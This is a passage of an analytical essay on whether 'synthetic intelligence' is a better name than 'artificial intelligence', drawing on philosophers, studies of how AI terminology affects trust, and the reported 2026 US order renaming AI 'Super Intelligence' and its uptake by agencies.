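Diane Law (1994), in *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence*, used rubies instead of diamonds and reached a different conclusion about which machines might be synthetic. She reserved "synthetic intelligence" for attempts to build a mind out of brain-like neural networks. She considered programs for practical tasks, in which a programmer has specified what to do in each situation, "artificial" in the way an artificial flower is.

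Law was replying to the philosopher John Searle. Searle had argued that a man who follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters does not understand Chinese, and that a computer following a program does not understand it either. He extended the argument to neural networks by imagining a gym full of English speakers, each doing the work of one neuron. Law answered that no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. She agreed that the gym as a whole understands nothing, but thought this was because it had no contact with the things the words refer to. In her view, sensors and limbs could provide that contact.

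Law also thought that networks learn more like people do. Before an ordinary classification program of the time could distinguish a teacup from a mug, a programmer had to specify what to compare, such as the thickness of the china or the size of the handle. A network can discover useful features on its own, often ones that people would not have thought of. She acknowledged that extracting what such a network has learned is difficult and perhaps impossible.

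The methods of Law's networks are therefore both undesigned and hard to read, as in the first steps of the argument. But she calls the networks synthetic because they resemble the brain, not because of either property. Today's language models do poorly by this standard. Law set aside networks whose builders made no attempt at biological realism, and she accepted that networks trained by backpropagation, as language models are, work very differently from anything known about the brain.

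Haugeland applied "synthetic" to symbolic programs, while Law, who had doubts about those programs, applied it to neural networks. The comparison with gems cannot show which of them is right, because each combines it with a different theory of what intelligence is.

Later writers gave the term other meanings. David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel also stressed that a machine's intelligence could be genuine, but they called their 1998 textbook *Computational Intelligence*. Joscha Bach's 2009 book *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* is about PSI, an architecture for a mind with its own motives. The name "synthetic intelligence" helped separate such work from earlier AI.

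Rapaport considers "synthetic" more accurate than "artificial", for Haugeland's reason, but prefers "computational" to both. He sees AI as the study of whether cognition can be computed, much as computational chemistry uses computation to study chemistry. The name "synthetic intelligence" would also keep "intelligence", the more disputed word. Rapaport would replace it because it makes people think of IQ, whereas the field also studies perception, memory, language and planning.

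In *Intelligence as Computation*, Oliver Brock (2024) uses "synthetic intelligence" for every attempt to recreate biological intelligence in artefacts, including work on robots' bodies. He avoids "artificial intelligence" because heavy use has made it ambiguous, and he contrasts "synthetic" with "natural" rather than "biological" because people might one day discover an intelligence that is natural but not biological. But he also discusses seven kinds of intelligence that researchers in this area have named, including "physical", "embodied", "morphological" and "mechanical" intelligence, and finds that the definitions make no sense when taken together. This suggests that a new adjective may not bring clarity.

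An undated personal post, taylor.town's *Synthetic Intelligence*, calls a machine that behaves intelligently "synthetic" if it has conscious experiences and "artificial" if it does not. Its author fears that without this distinction, people will treat conscious machines as mere substitutes for humans.

### Is the intelligence real?

People who say "synthetic intelligence" may be making three claims: that people made the intelligence, that it is real, and that they made it by putting parts together. Nobody disputes the first claim, which "artificial" expresses just as well. The main dispute is over whether the intelligence is real.

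Chemists analysed gems before they could synthesise them. Vauquelin found chromium in rubies and emeralds, and others worked out that a ruby is aluminium oxide with a trace of chromium. According to Distillations, a magazine on the history of science, this knowledge led researchers to imagine making the stones, though they could not do it immediately. When they succeeded, they could check the product against the natural stone.

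AI developers work in the opposite order, building systems that write, calculate and play games before there is an agreed account of natural intelligence to compare them with. Brock notes that no succinct definition of the mechanism of intelligence exists, and that researchers agree only on the circular statement that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Calling a language model's intelligence real "as a synthetic diamond is a real diamond" therefore assumes the result of a comparison that nobody knows how to make.

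Searle thought that such a comparison would count against the machines. In 1980 he wrote that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave them wet, and asked why a simulation of mental processes should have mental processes. By the same reasoning, the comparison with gems should include computer models of diamonds as well as glass imitations and laboratory diamonds. Such a model can track every carbon atom correctly but cannot scratch a window. Searle regarded the brain as a thinking machine and did not deny that people could build another. But he held that it would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and that no program could supply these by itself.

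Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (2003), in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their AI textbook, reply that whether a simulation is the real thing depends on what is simulated. A computer simulation of addition is addition, and a simulation of a chess game is a chess game. Even some simulated storms make people wet, as when a film crew uses sprinklers and wind machines. Russell and Norvig ask whether mental processes are more like storms or addition.

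Some people regard this as a question about words. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that the question of whether machines can think is about as relevant as the question of whether submarines can swim. Russell and Norvig point out that English speakers say aeroplanes fly but don't say submarines swim, because "swim" has come to mean moving through water by moving parts of the body. In Russian, the equivalent verb does apply to ships. These differences in usage don't affect the work of naval engineers. In 1997, the AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that saying the chess computer Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

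In other cases, the answer depends on where a thing comes from. Dennett pointed out that a wine chemically identical to Château Latour would still be a fake if it were made elsewhere, whereas any vodka is real vodka, whoever makes it. A perfect copy of a Picasso is also a forgery. But chemists accepted that the urea Friedrich Wöhler made in a laboratory was urea, because it had the right physical properties. Russell and Norvig conclude that convention decides whether people judge an artefact by its behaviour or by its pedigree, and that no convention exists for artificial minds.

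Someone who says "synthetic intelligence" has already rejected pedigree as the standard. If intelligence were like Château Latour, the phrase would be a contradiction. There are good reasons to reject pedigree, because people would hardly stop calling a friend intelligent on learning that he came from another planet. But that does not settle which of the other standards is right, and they give different verdicts on a trained language model:

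| | What makes a machine's intelligence real | Verdict on a trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Haugeland (1981) | The same computational structure as natural thought | Unknown, because nobody has a full account of either |
| Law | Brain-like structure and contact with the world | Doubtful, because it learns by backpropagation and mainly from text |
| Searle | Causal powers equal to the brain's | Not real merely because it runs the right program |
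| Rapaport | Carrying out algorithms for cognitive tasks | Real for each task whose algorithm it carries out |
| taylor.town | Conscious experience | Unknown |

Rapaport's standard is the easiest to apply, and it gives a sensible result for narrow tasks. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and got 95, it really added them, although its method was not the one taught at school. The standard is less helpful for intelligence as a whole, because critics such as Searle deny that doing enough such tasks amounts to understanding.

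### Does the lack of a designer matter?

None of these standards covers whether a person designed the machine's method. Yet many people feel that a network that learned its own method is closer to real intelligence than a program that follows instructions. This may stem from the old objection that computers "can only do what we tell them", which *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* lists among the most common arguments against AI. Nobody told the modular addition network to place numbers on circles, so the objection does not seem to apply to it.

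The same paper's general reply to such objections is that no test of thinking is acceptable if people would fail it too. A child who adds by carrying the 1 is following a procedure that other people designed and taught her, but she is really adding. Nobody designed the growth of the R pentomino in the Game of Life, and nobody thinks that the pattern is intelligent. Whether a method was designed therefore does not determine whether the thinking is real. A programmer could write a one-line program for addition modulo 113, and its sums would be as real as the trained network's.

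The feeling has more basis as a point about credit. If a chess program wins because its authors understood chess, the intelligence can be credited to them, but not if the program learned how to win by itself. Even for a trained network, though, some of the credit belongs elsewhere, since a language model learns from an enormous amount of text in which people have already reasoned, explained and argued. To the extent that the point about credit holds, it shows that the ability is *learned*, which people can say without the word "synthetic".

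Simon's definitions are another problem for the fourth step. He described artificial things as synthesised by human beings "though not always or usually with full forethought". Maize and cattle are artificial in this sense, although no breeder planned them gene by gene, and so is a network whose weights nobody chose. He also pointed out that "synthetic" often means "designed" or "composed", as when engineers contrast synthesis with analysis. In that sense, "synthetic" suits an undesigned system less well than "artificial" does.

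### Growing and putting together

The claim about putting parts together seems wrong for a trained network at first, because developers do not assemble it from components whose functions they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* defines AI as intelligence that is "made, not grown", while Amodei and others compare training to growing a plant.

But laboratory gems are grown too. Arem explains that melting aluminium oxide with a trace of chromium is often enough to make a synthetic ruby. The manufacturer chooses the ingredients and conditions, and as the melt cools the atoms settle into a crystal without anyone placing them. Developers likewise choose the architecture, the data and the objective, and training sets the weights. The encyclopedia's phrase does not really conflict with this, because its purpose is to keep human beings, including those conceived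 in a test tube, out of the category of machines.

In this respect, "synthetic" suits training better than it suits the hand-written programs for which Haugeland used it. However, a ruby's atoms repeat one small pattern that chemists know in advance, and nobody has found such a pattern in a large network. The comparison also does not support the idea that what grows cannot be explained, since chemists can explain the structure of a laboratory ruby very well even though nobody positions its atoms.

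### What people now hear in "synthetic"

Haugeland's argument depends on a contrast between "artificial" and "synthetic", but people use both words inconsistently. Russell and Norvig note that artificial sweeteners are sweeteners and artificial insemination is insemination, whereas artificial flowers are not flowers. Similarly, a synthetic ruby is a ruby, but synthetic leather is usually plastic, and the most common synthetic rubber is chemically different from natural rubber. Usage varies even for gems, as the subtitle of the article *Replicating Nature's Treasures* calls laboratory stones "artificial gemstones". In all these phrases, people know whether the man-made version counts as real from the thing itself, not from the adjective.

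Since the 1980s, "synthetic" has also become a common word for what AI systems produce. Synthetic data comes from a program instead of from measurements or records of the world. David Berry (2025), in *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, uses "synthetic media" for machine-generated text, images and music, and worries that they make it harder for people to establish what is true. In one of his examples, people earn money from music streaming services by generating large numbers of tracks with software and having bots play them. He cites an estimate that up to 10% of all streams in 2021 may have come from such artificial listening. Berry calls the bots a "synthetic audience", using the word for something fake, which is the meaning Haugeland wanted it to exclude.

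A synthetic ruby matches a natural one, but Berry stresses that a generated picture may have no original. People who know the word "synthetic" mainly from warnings about generated images are unlikely to think of rubies when they hear "synthetic intelligence". Some may take it to mean intelligence about synthetic media, or a more technical way of saying "fake".

A man-made ruby can be a real ruby, chemically identical to a natural one, and still be worth less to buyers who care where it came from. *Replicating Nature's Treasures* quotes George Kunz of the jewellers Tiffany, who examined some early man-made rubies. "One will be nature's gem, and the other the gem made by man," he said. He saw little danger that man-made rubies would displace natural ones, because some people would always want what was hard to obtain.

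### Whether to adopt the term

The best argument for "synthetic intelligence" treats it as a name for a goal or a hypothesis. "Artificial" can mean "man-made" or "sham", and careless writers can confuse the two, concluding that a machine's intelligence must be fake because people built the machine. A second word could help them keep the senses separate. Researchers could then ask whether a particular system has synthetic intelligence or only imitates intelligence, and say what evidence would decide it. Haugeland used the term in roughly this way, with a definite theory of what the machine and the mind would have in common. Using the term this way does not commit anyone to the view that today's chatbots have real intelligence.

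The case against "synthetic intelligence" is stronger when people use the term to label existing systems. If they mean only that people made the intelligence, "synthetic" adds nothing to "artificial" in Simon's neutral sense. If they also mean that the intelligence is real in the way a synthetic diamond is, they are claiming that it has the essential properties of natural intelligence, and they need to explain what those are. This is a particular problem for Hargadon, who wanted a term that did not use human cognition as the benchmark. A synthetic diamond counts as a diamond because it meets the benchmark set by natural diamonds, so the comparison would not fit a machine that was intelligent in its own way.

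The black-box problem doesn't favour the new word either. If researchers could explain every step in a language model, its intelligence would be no less man-made and no more or less genuine than before. Writers can call a model's methods "learned" or "trained" to point out that nobody wrote them. If they mean that nobody understands those methods, they can say so directly, and others can check whether that is true of the behaviour in question.

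## What changing the name does: experiments and a United States order

Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned his fellow AI researchers about how they named parts of their programs. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" may mislead many people, "most prominently himself", into assuming that it understands something, although he has not shown that it does. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. Melanie Mitchell, who with two co-authors asked for stricter evidence of emergence in language models, uses his phrase "wishful mnemonics" for a common fallacy about AI.

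Some programs stored facts as links between named items, such as "happiness is a state of mind". *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, points out that the item HAPPINESS contained nothing but its name. McDermott suggested replacing such names with meaningless symbols. If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the program runs as before, but the statement that happiness is a G1073 looks much more doubtful.

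The same test works on the labels interpretability researchers give to features. If OpenAI's team had named GPT-4o's "toxic persona" feature G0034, their explanation would still hold, because it relies on interventions. A feature that has only a label fails the test.

### Rival names

Most alternatives to "artificial intelligence" set lower expectations. "Complex information processing", which Herbert Simon's group preferred, describes what a program does without calling it intelligent. "Computational intelligence", Rapaport's choice, describes how the machine works. "Large language model" is more specific, so it suits the systems behind chatbots but not a network that plays chess or adds numbers.

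The linguist Emily Bender (2026) raises a more basic objection in her article *Artificial Intelligence*. She argues that people use the term "artificial intelligence" as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, but that it does not. If she is right, replacing "artificial" with "synthetic" would not help, because the new term would not refer to a coherent set of technologies either.

The programmer Simon Willison defended the old name in a January 2024 blog post, "It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence". He had preferred to write about "large language models", but many people do not know that term, and researchers have called their field artificial intelligence since the 1950s. Willison wanted to be understood in conversation, and a familiar name helps with that even if Bender is right about its faults.

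### What people infer from a term

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested whether the term used for a system affects what people think of it. They ran two online experiments, mostly with British participants. They suspected that the term mattered because many earlier studies had told people little about the system beyond the term used for it. In one of those earlier studies, participants recorded answers to job interview questions and were told only that a "computer" would analyse their answers.

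In the first experiment, 397 participants each saw one of ten terms: "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "automated system", "computer", "computer program", "decision support system", "machine learning", "robot", "sophisticated statistical model" or "technical system". The term came with no description. Participants rated whatever it brought to mind on six properties, answering several questions about each on a scale from 1 to 5.

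| Property | Share of the variation in ratings explained by the term | How "artificial intelligence" compared |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% | Less familiar than "computer" or "algorithm", more than "robot" |
| Tangibility | 36% | Less tangible than "computer" or "robot", more than "algorithm" |
| Competence | 18% | More competent than "algorithm" or "machine learning" |
| Controllability | 14% | Less controllable than "computer", "computer program" or "robot" |
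| Humanlike qualities | 14% | More humanlike than most of the other terms |
| Complexity | 11% | More complex than "computer" or "automated system" |

The term therefore creates expectations before anyone has seen a system work, including some of the kind that worried McDermott. People credited "artificial intelligence" with more humanlike qualities than a "computer program", though both terms could describe the same software.

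The participants then rated how well the system would do 13 tasks, from 1 (worse than a human) to 5 (better). The term made no significant difference. Average ratings for the other terms ranged from 0.14 points below the rating for "artificial intelligence" ("decision support system") to 0.04 points above it ("computer"). The task mattered about ten times as much. In the fitted model, "artificial intelligence" scored about 3.8 for predicting the weather and 1.9 for diagnosing mental illness.

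Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with people may have hidden an effect of the term, since participants may have thought of every system as "not a human". The study could also have missed a real gap as small as a quarter of a point, because the standard errors were about 0.13 to 0.14. A gap as large as the one between weather forecasting and diagnosing mental illness would have been obvious.

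### Fairness and trust at work

The second experiment, with 622 participants, repeated part of a well-known study by Lee. Her participants had trusted an "algorithm" less than a human manager with tasks that seem to need human skills, but not clearly less with more mechanical tasks. Langer and colleagues reused two of her task descriptions and varied who or what made the decision.

Each participant read one of two stories about a worker called Chris, in which a decision was made by an "algorithm", an "automated system", "artificial intelligence", a "computer program", a "robot", a "sophisticated statistical model" or a manager. In the mechanical task, Chris worked in a factory, and the decision-maker used data on past breakdowns to choose a machine component for him to check. In the other, he worked in a customer service centre, and the decision-maker evaluated his performance from the content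 and tone of his calls.

One question measured fairness and another measured trust, both on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants rated the decision as fairer when it came from an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it came from "artificial intelligence". They also trusted the "algorithm", the "sophisticated statistical model" and the "robot" more than "artificial intelligence". Seven further questions measured procedural justice, for example by asking whether the procedure was free of bias, and the term made no difference on that measure. Langer and colleagues suggest that small effects may cancel out when researchers average several questions, in which case the results for single questions are less robust than they look.

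Strictly speaking, the reported differences in fairness and trust apply only to the evaluation of calls, although the paper describes them as overall effects. The analysis used that task as its baseline and allowed the effect of each term to vary by task. "Sophisticated statistical model" received the best ratings for fairness and trust when the system evaluated calls, but the worst when it assigned maintenance work in a factory. The experiment did not test any explanation for this difference.

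The comparison with the manager was more consistent. For evaluating calls, participants considered the system less fair and less trustworthy than a person, whatever it was called. For assigning maintenance, they saw no significant difference in fairness under any term. They did trust the system significantly less than the manager in that task when it was called "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "automated system" or "sophisticated statistical model", but not when it was called "computer program" or "robot". Langer and colleagues conclude that a researcher's choice of word could decide whether an attempt to replicate Lee's study appears to succeed. This is a reasonable warning, but each group in the maintenance task had only about 45 people, so one comparison can just reach significance and another just miss it even if people react to the two terms in nearly the same way.

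Langer and colleagues also ask whether wording helps explain a conflict between two earlier studies. Lee found that people preferred a human manager to an "algorithm" for hiring, while Marcinkowski and colleagues found that people preferred an "AI technology" to humans for university admissions. Wording may have contributed, but the second experiment by Langer and colleagues does not support a simple version of this explanation, because the "algorithm" seemed fairer in that experiment.

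A more impressive name did not bring more trust either. The first group of participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more competent than an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model", but the second group trusted it less than either alternative to evaluate an employee. The comparison is rough because the groups were made up of different people and only the second read about a specific decision.

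### Humanlike descriptions and untested names

Critics of AI marketing often suspect that humanlike wording makes people trust a system too much. In 2024 Nanna Inie and colleagues, including Bender, tested this in "From 'AI' to Probabilistic Automation". They showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products. Some read humanlike wording, which might present a system as knowing things or acting on its own, and others read versions without it. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with humanlike descriptions. The type of product had more influence on trust than the wording did, much as the task did in Langer and colleagues' first experiment.

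Nobody seems to have tested how people react to the term "synthetic intelligence". Langer and colleagues did not include it, and their results are a poor guide to how people would respond. To choose terms for the second experiment, they used a neural network that converts each phrase into 512 numbers, and grouped phrases with similar numbers. "Artificial intelligence" and "robot" ended up in the same group, yet participants trusted the robot more. So people may react differently to "synthetic intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" even if the two terms are close in meaning. The associations of "synthetic" are also too mixed to support a prediction.

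The experiments were also done before, or soon after, chatbots became widely known. Langer and colleagues published theirs in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People who now use a language model every day can also judge it from experience, so the word used for it may affect them less.

### Executive Order 14434

The United States government began a much larger name change on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Trump chose the name after holding a poll on the social network X, as the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported in *एआई की जगह ‘सुपर इंटेलिजेंस’*. The options included "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence".

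Hindustan Times printed the order in full. The official reason, given in the order's first section, is that today's technology far exceeds what scientists had in mind when they named the field seventy years ago. The order states that the most advanced systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and that the new term better captures their promise and potential.

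The newspaper also reported a motive the order does not mention, which was to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. Many Americans blamed the technology for higher electricity prices and feared for their jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI, and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. These complaints concern what the technology does and costs, so it is hard to see how a new name would address them.

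The second section applies to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies do not have to change existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. The order sets no penalty for using them and places no duties on private parties, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The firm still advised companies to choose their wording carefully in proposals and filings, and to consider keeping the old terms when they cite existing laws or contracts.

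Under the order's third section, "Super Intelligence" covers exactly what federal law already defines as "artificial intelligence", until Congress or the president decides otherwise. That definition is in a chapter of the U.S. Code titled "National Artificial Intelligence Initiative", a title the order cannot change. It applies to machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set, as quoted by Black Engineer in *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* (2026).

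That definition arguably includes even an ordinary spam filter. The first section justifies the new name by what the most advanced systems can do, but the third applies it to all the others too. Applying McDermott's test by replacing "Super Intelligence" with "G0034" throughout does not affect the definition or the instructions to agencies, but it weakens the justification, which depends on what readers associate with the word "super".

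### Two complaints about "artificial"

Trump told reporters, "We're using the word super because the other word is a fake word," according to Tom's Hardware in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He may have meant that the term is bogus or that "artificial" sounds like "fake". His later post, "It's SUPER, not Artificial!", quoted in The Daily Beast's *Confused Trump Tells Fox Host Feds Are Watching Her Words*, fits the second reading better. If that is what he meant, he shares this complaint with people who prefer "synthetic".

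The two replacements make different claims, however. Calling a machine's intelligence "synthetic" in Haugeland's sense means that people made it and that it is real, while calling it "super" means only that there is a great deal of it. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. A child's intelligence is real without being superhuman, and a chess computer's ability to beat every human player doesn't settle whether it really thinks.

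The claims also need different evidence. Researchers can compare a system's abilities with people's by testing both, but to show that its intelligence is real, they first need a theory of what intelligence is. Under the order, however, even a test of ability would be irrelevant, because the legal definition of "Super Intelligence" sets no minimum level of ability and could cover a program that performed badly at everything.

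The new name also clashes with "superintelligence," which researchers had long used for a possible future AI that surpasses people at every kind of thinking. Tom's Hardware judged that the best current models were nowhere near that level. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the government's term more aspirational than accurate.

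The confusion could have practical consequences. According to Tom's Hardware, Senator Bernie Sanders and a Democratic colleague from Texas have proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The two lawmakers mean a hypothetical system, but federal agencies now use almost the same word for software they already have.

### Adoption and resistance

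The order set no deadline for agencies to switch. Three days after the order, the White House website still carried the phrase "Lead the World in AI", as Inside the Suits noted in *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The page did not violate the order, so such remnants show the pace of the change but are little evidence that agencies are disobeying.

The National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology soon said they were updating the wording of their communications, and the National Institutes of Health warned readers that they might see both terms for a while. Black Engineer reported that the Navy gave commanders 30 days to check their public releases, internal websites and presentations. In October the State Department extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but left legal language and historical records unchanged, according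 to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). The immigration enforcement agency ICE began asking for "SI-powered" surveillance technology in its tenders.

On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, as The Vanguard USA reported in *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office received a new logo and web address. Its existing programmes, requests for bids and partnerships with companies continued as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which still used "AI" outside official names. The Marine Corps had told its personnel in October that the new term covered the same technologies and that the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use stayed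 the same.

People changed their speech more slowly than their documents. Amar Ujala reported that, a month after the order, researchers at the Pentagon and the national laboratories were still saying "AI" in meetings and interviews, then hesitantly correcting themselves. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had made the same slip.

Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have used the new term. At one White House event, Musk said "AI" and then corrected himself to "SI". But a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), said it was unclear how far technology leaders would go in adopting it. What executives say in front of the president is also weak evidence of what they say elsewhere.

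Much of the press kept the old name, and Trump objected repeatedly. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 27 October he criticised The Wall Street Journal and promised to ban the old term in "all relevant documents, and everything else". IBTimes UK pointed out in *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) that the order gives him no such power over newspapers or the public.

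A month later, during the Thanksgiving weekend, he complained that the Fox News host Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial". He added that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would soon make his term mandatory. The Daily Beast noted that the SEC has little power over broadcasters. It does have power over companies that sell shares to the public. According to Bloomberg, its staff could issue guidance or question companies about the wording of their filings. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule and a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it under the First Amendment as compelled speech. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately gave details.

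*Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, in IBTimes UK, quoted one critic of the idea, Billy Binion of the magazine Reason. He saw little difference between a president who enforces his preferred term for AI and the progressives whom conservatives accuse of policing language. By then, *‘Accuracy in language’*, in Hindustan Times, had concluded that the term had not gained acceptance. That seems true of the press, but official documents had changed considerably, and nobody appears to have counted how often people use each term.

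The order's effect on public opinion is also hard to judge. The midterm elections of November 2026 took place five weeks after Trump signed it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The new name had not stopped voters from caring about the subject. But many of them may hardly have heard the name by then, so the election was a poor test of whether a name can change attitudes over a longer period.

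### A definition for the law

The order could also have larger consequences because it required the president's science adviser to send him draft legislation defining "Super Intelligence" within 60 days. The draft had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of artificial intelligence, and propose changes to other laws that use the old term. Inside the Suits calculated that the draft was due on 28 November, the Saturday Trump complained about Bream.

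In early December there was still no sign of a published draft. The adviser may still have met the deadline, because the order does not require anyone to publish the draft, as Arnold & Porter had noted in advance. Only Congress can turn a draft into law, and the Democrats won majorities in both houses in the midterms, so from January 2027 Trump will need Democratic votes to pass a new definition.

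If Congress did pass one, the change of name could also change which systems existing laws cover. Suppose Congress defined "Super Intelligence" as systems that outperform people at most intellectual tasks, and substituted this for the old definition wherever it occurs. Laws that had applied to a bank's program for scoring loan applications would then stop applying to it, even though the program had not changed. A broader definition could bring in products that those laws had never covered.

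A legal definition could affect how much of a model its owner can keep secret, which is one sense of "black box." On the day Trump signed the order, he and the leaders of six technology companies also signed a voluntary agreement on controlling the companies' most advanced models. It calls for independent outside auditors and suggests that it may make sense to write such measures into law over time. If Congress did so, the legal definition would help determine which companies had to let auditors in, and those companies could keep less about their models secret. The auditors would find the models as hard to understand as the developers do.
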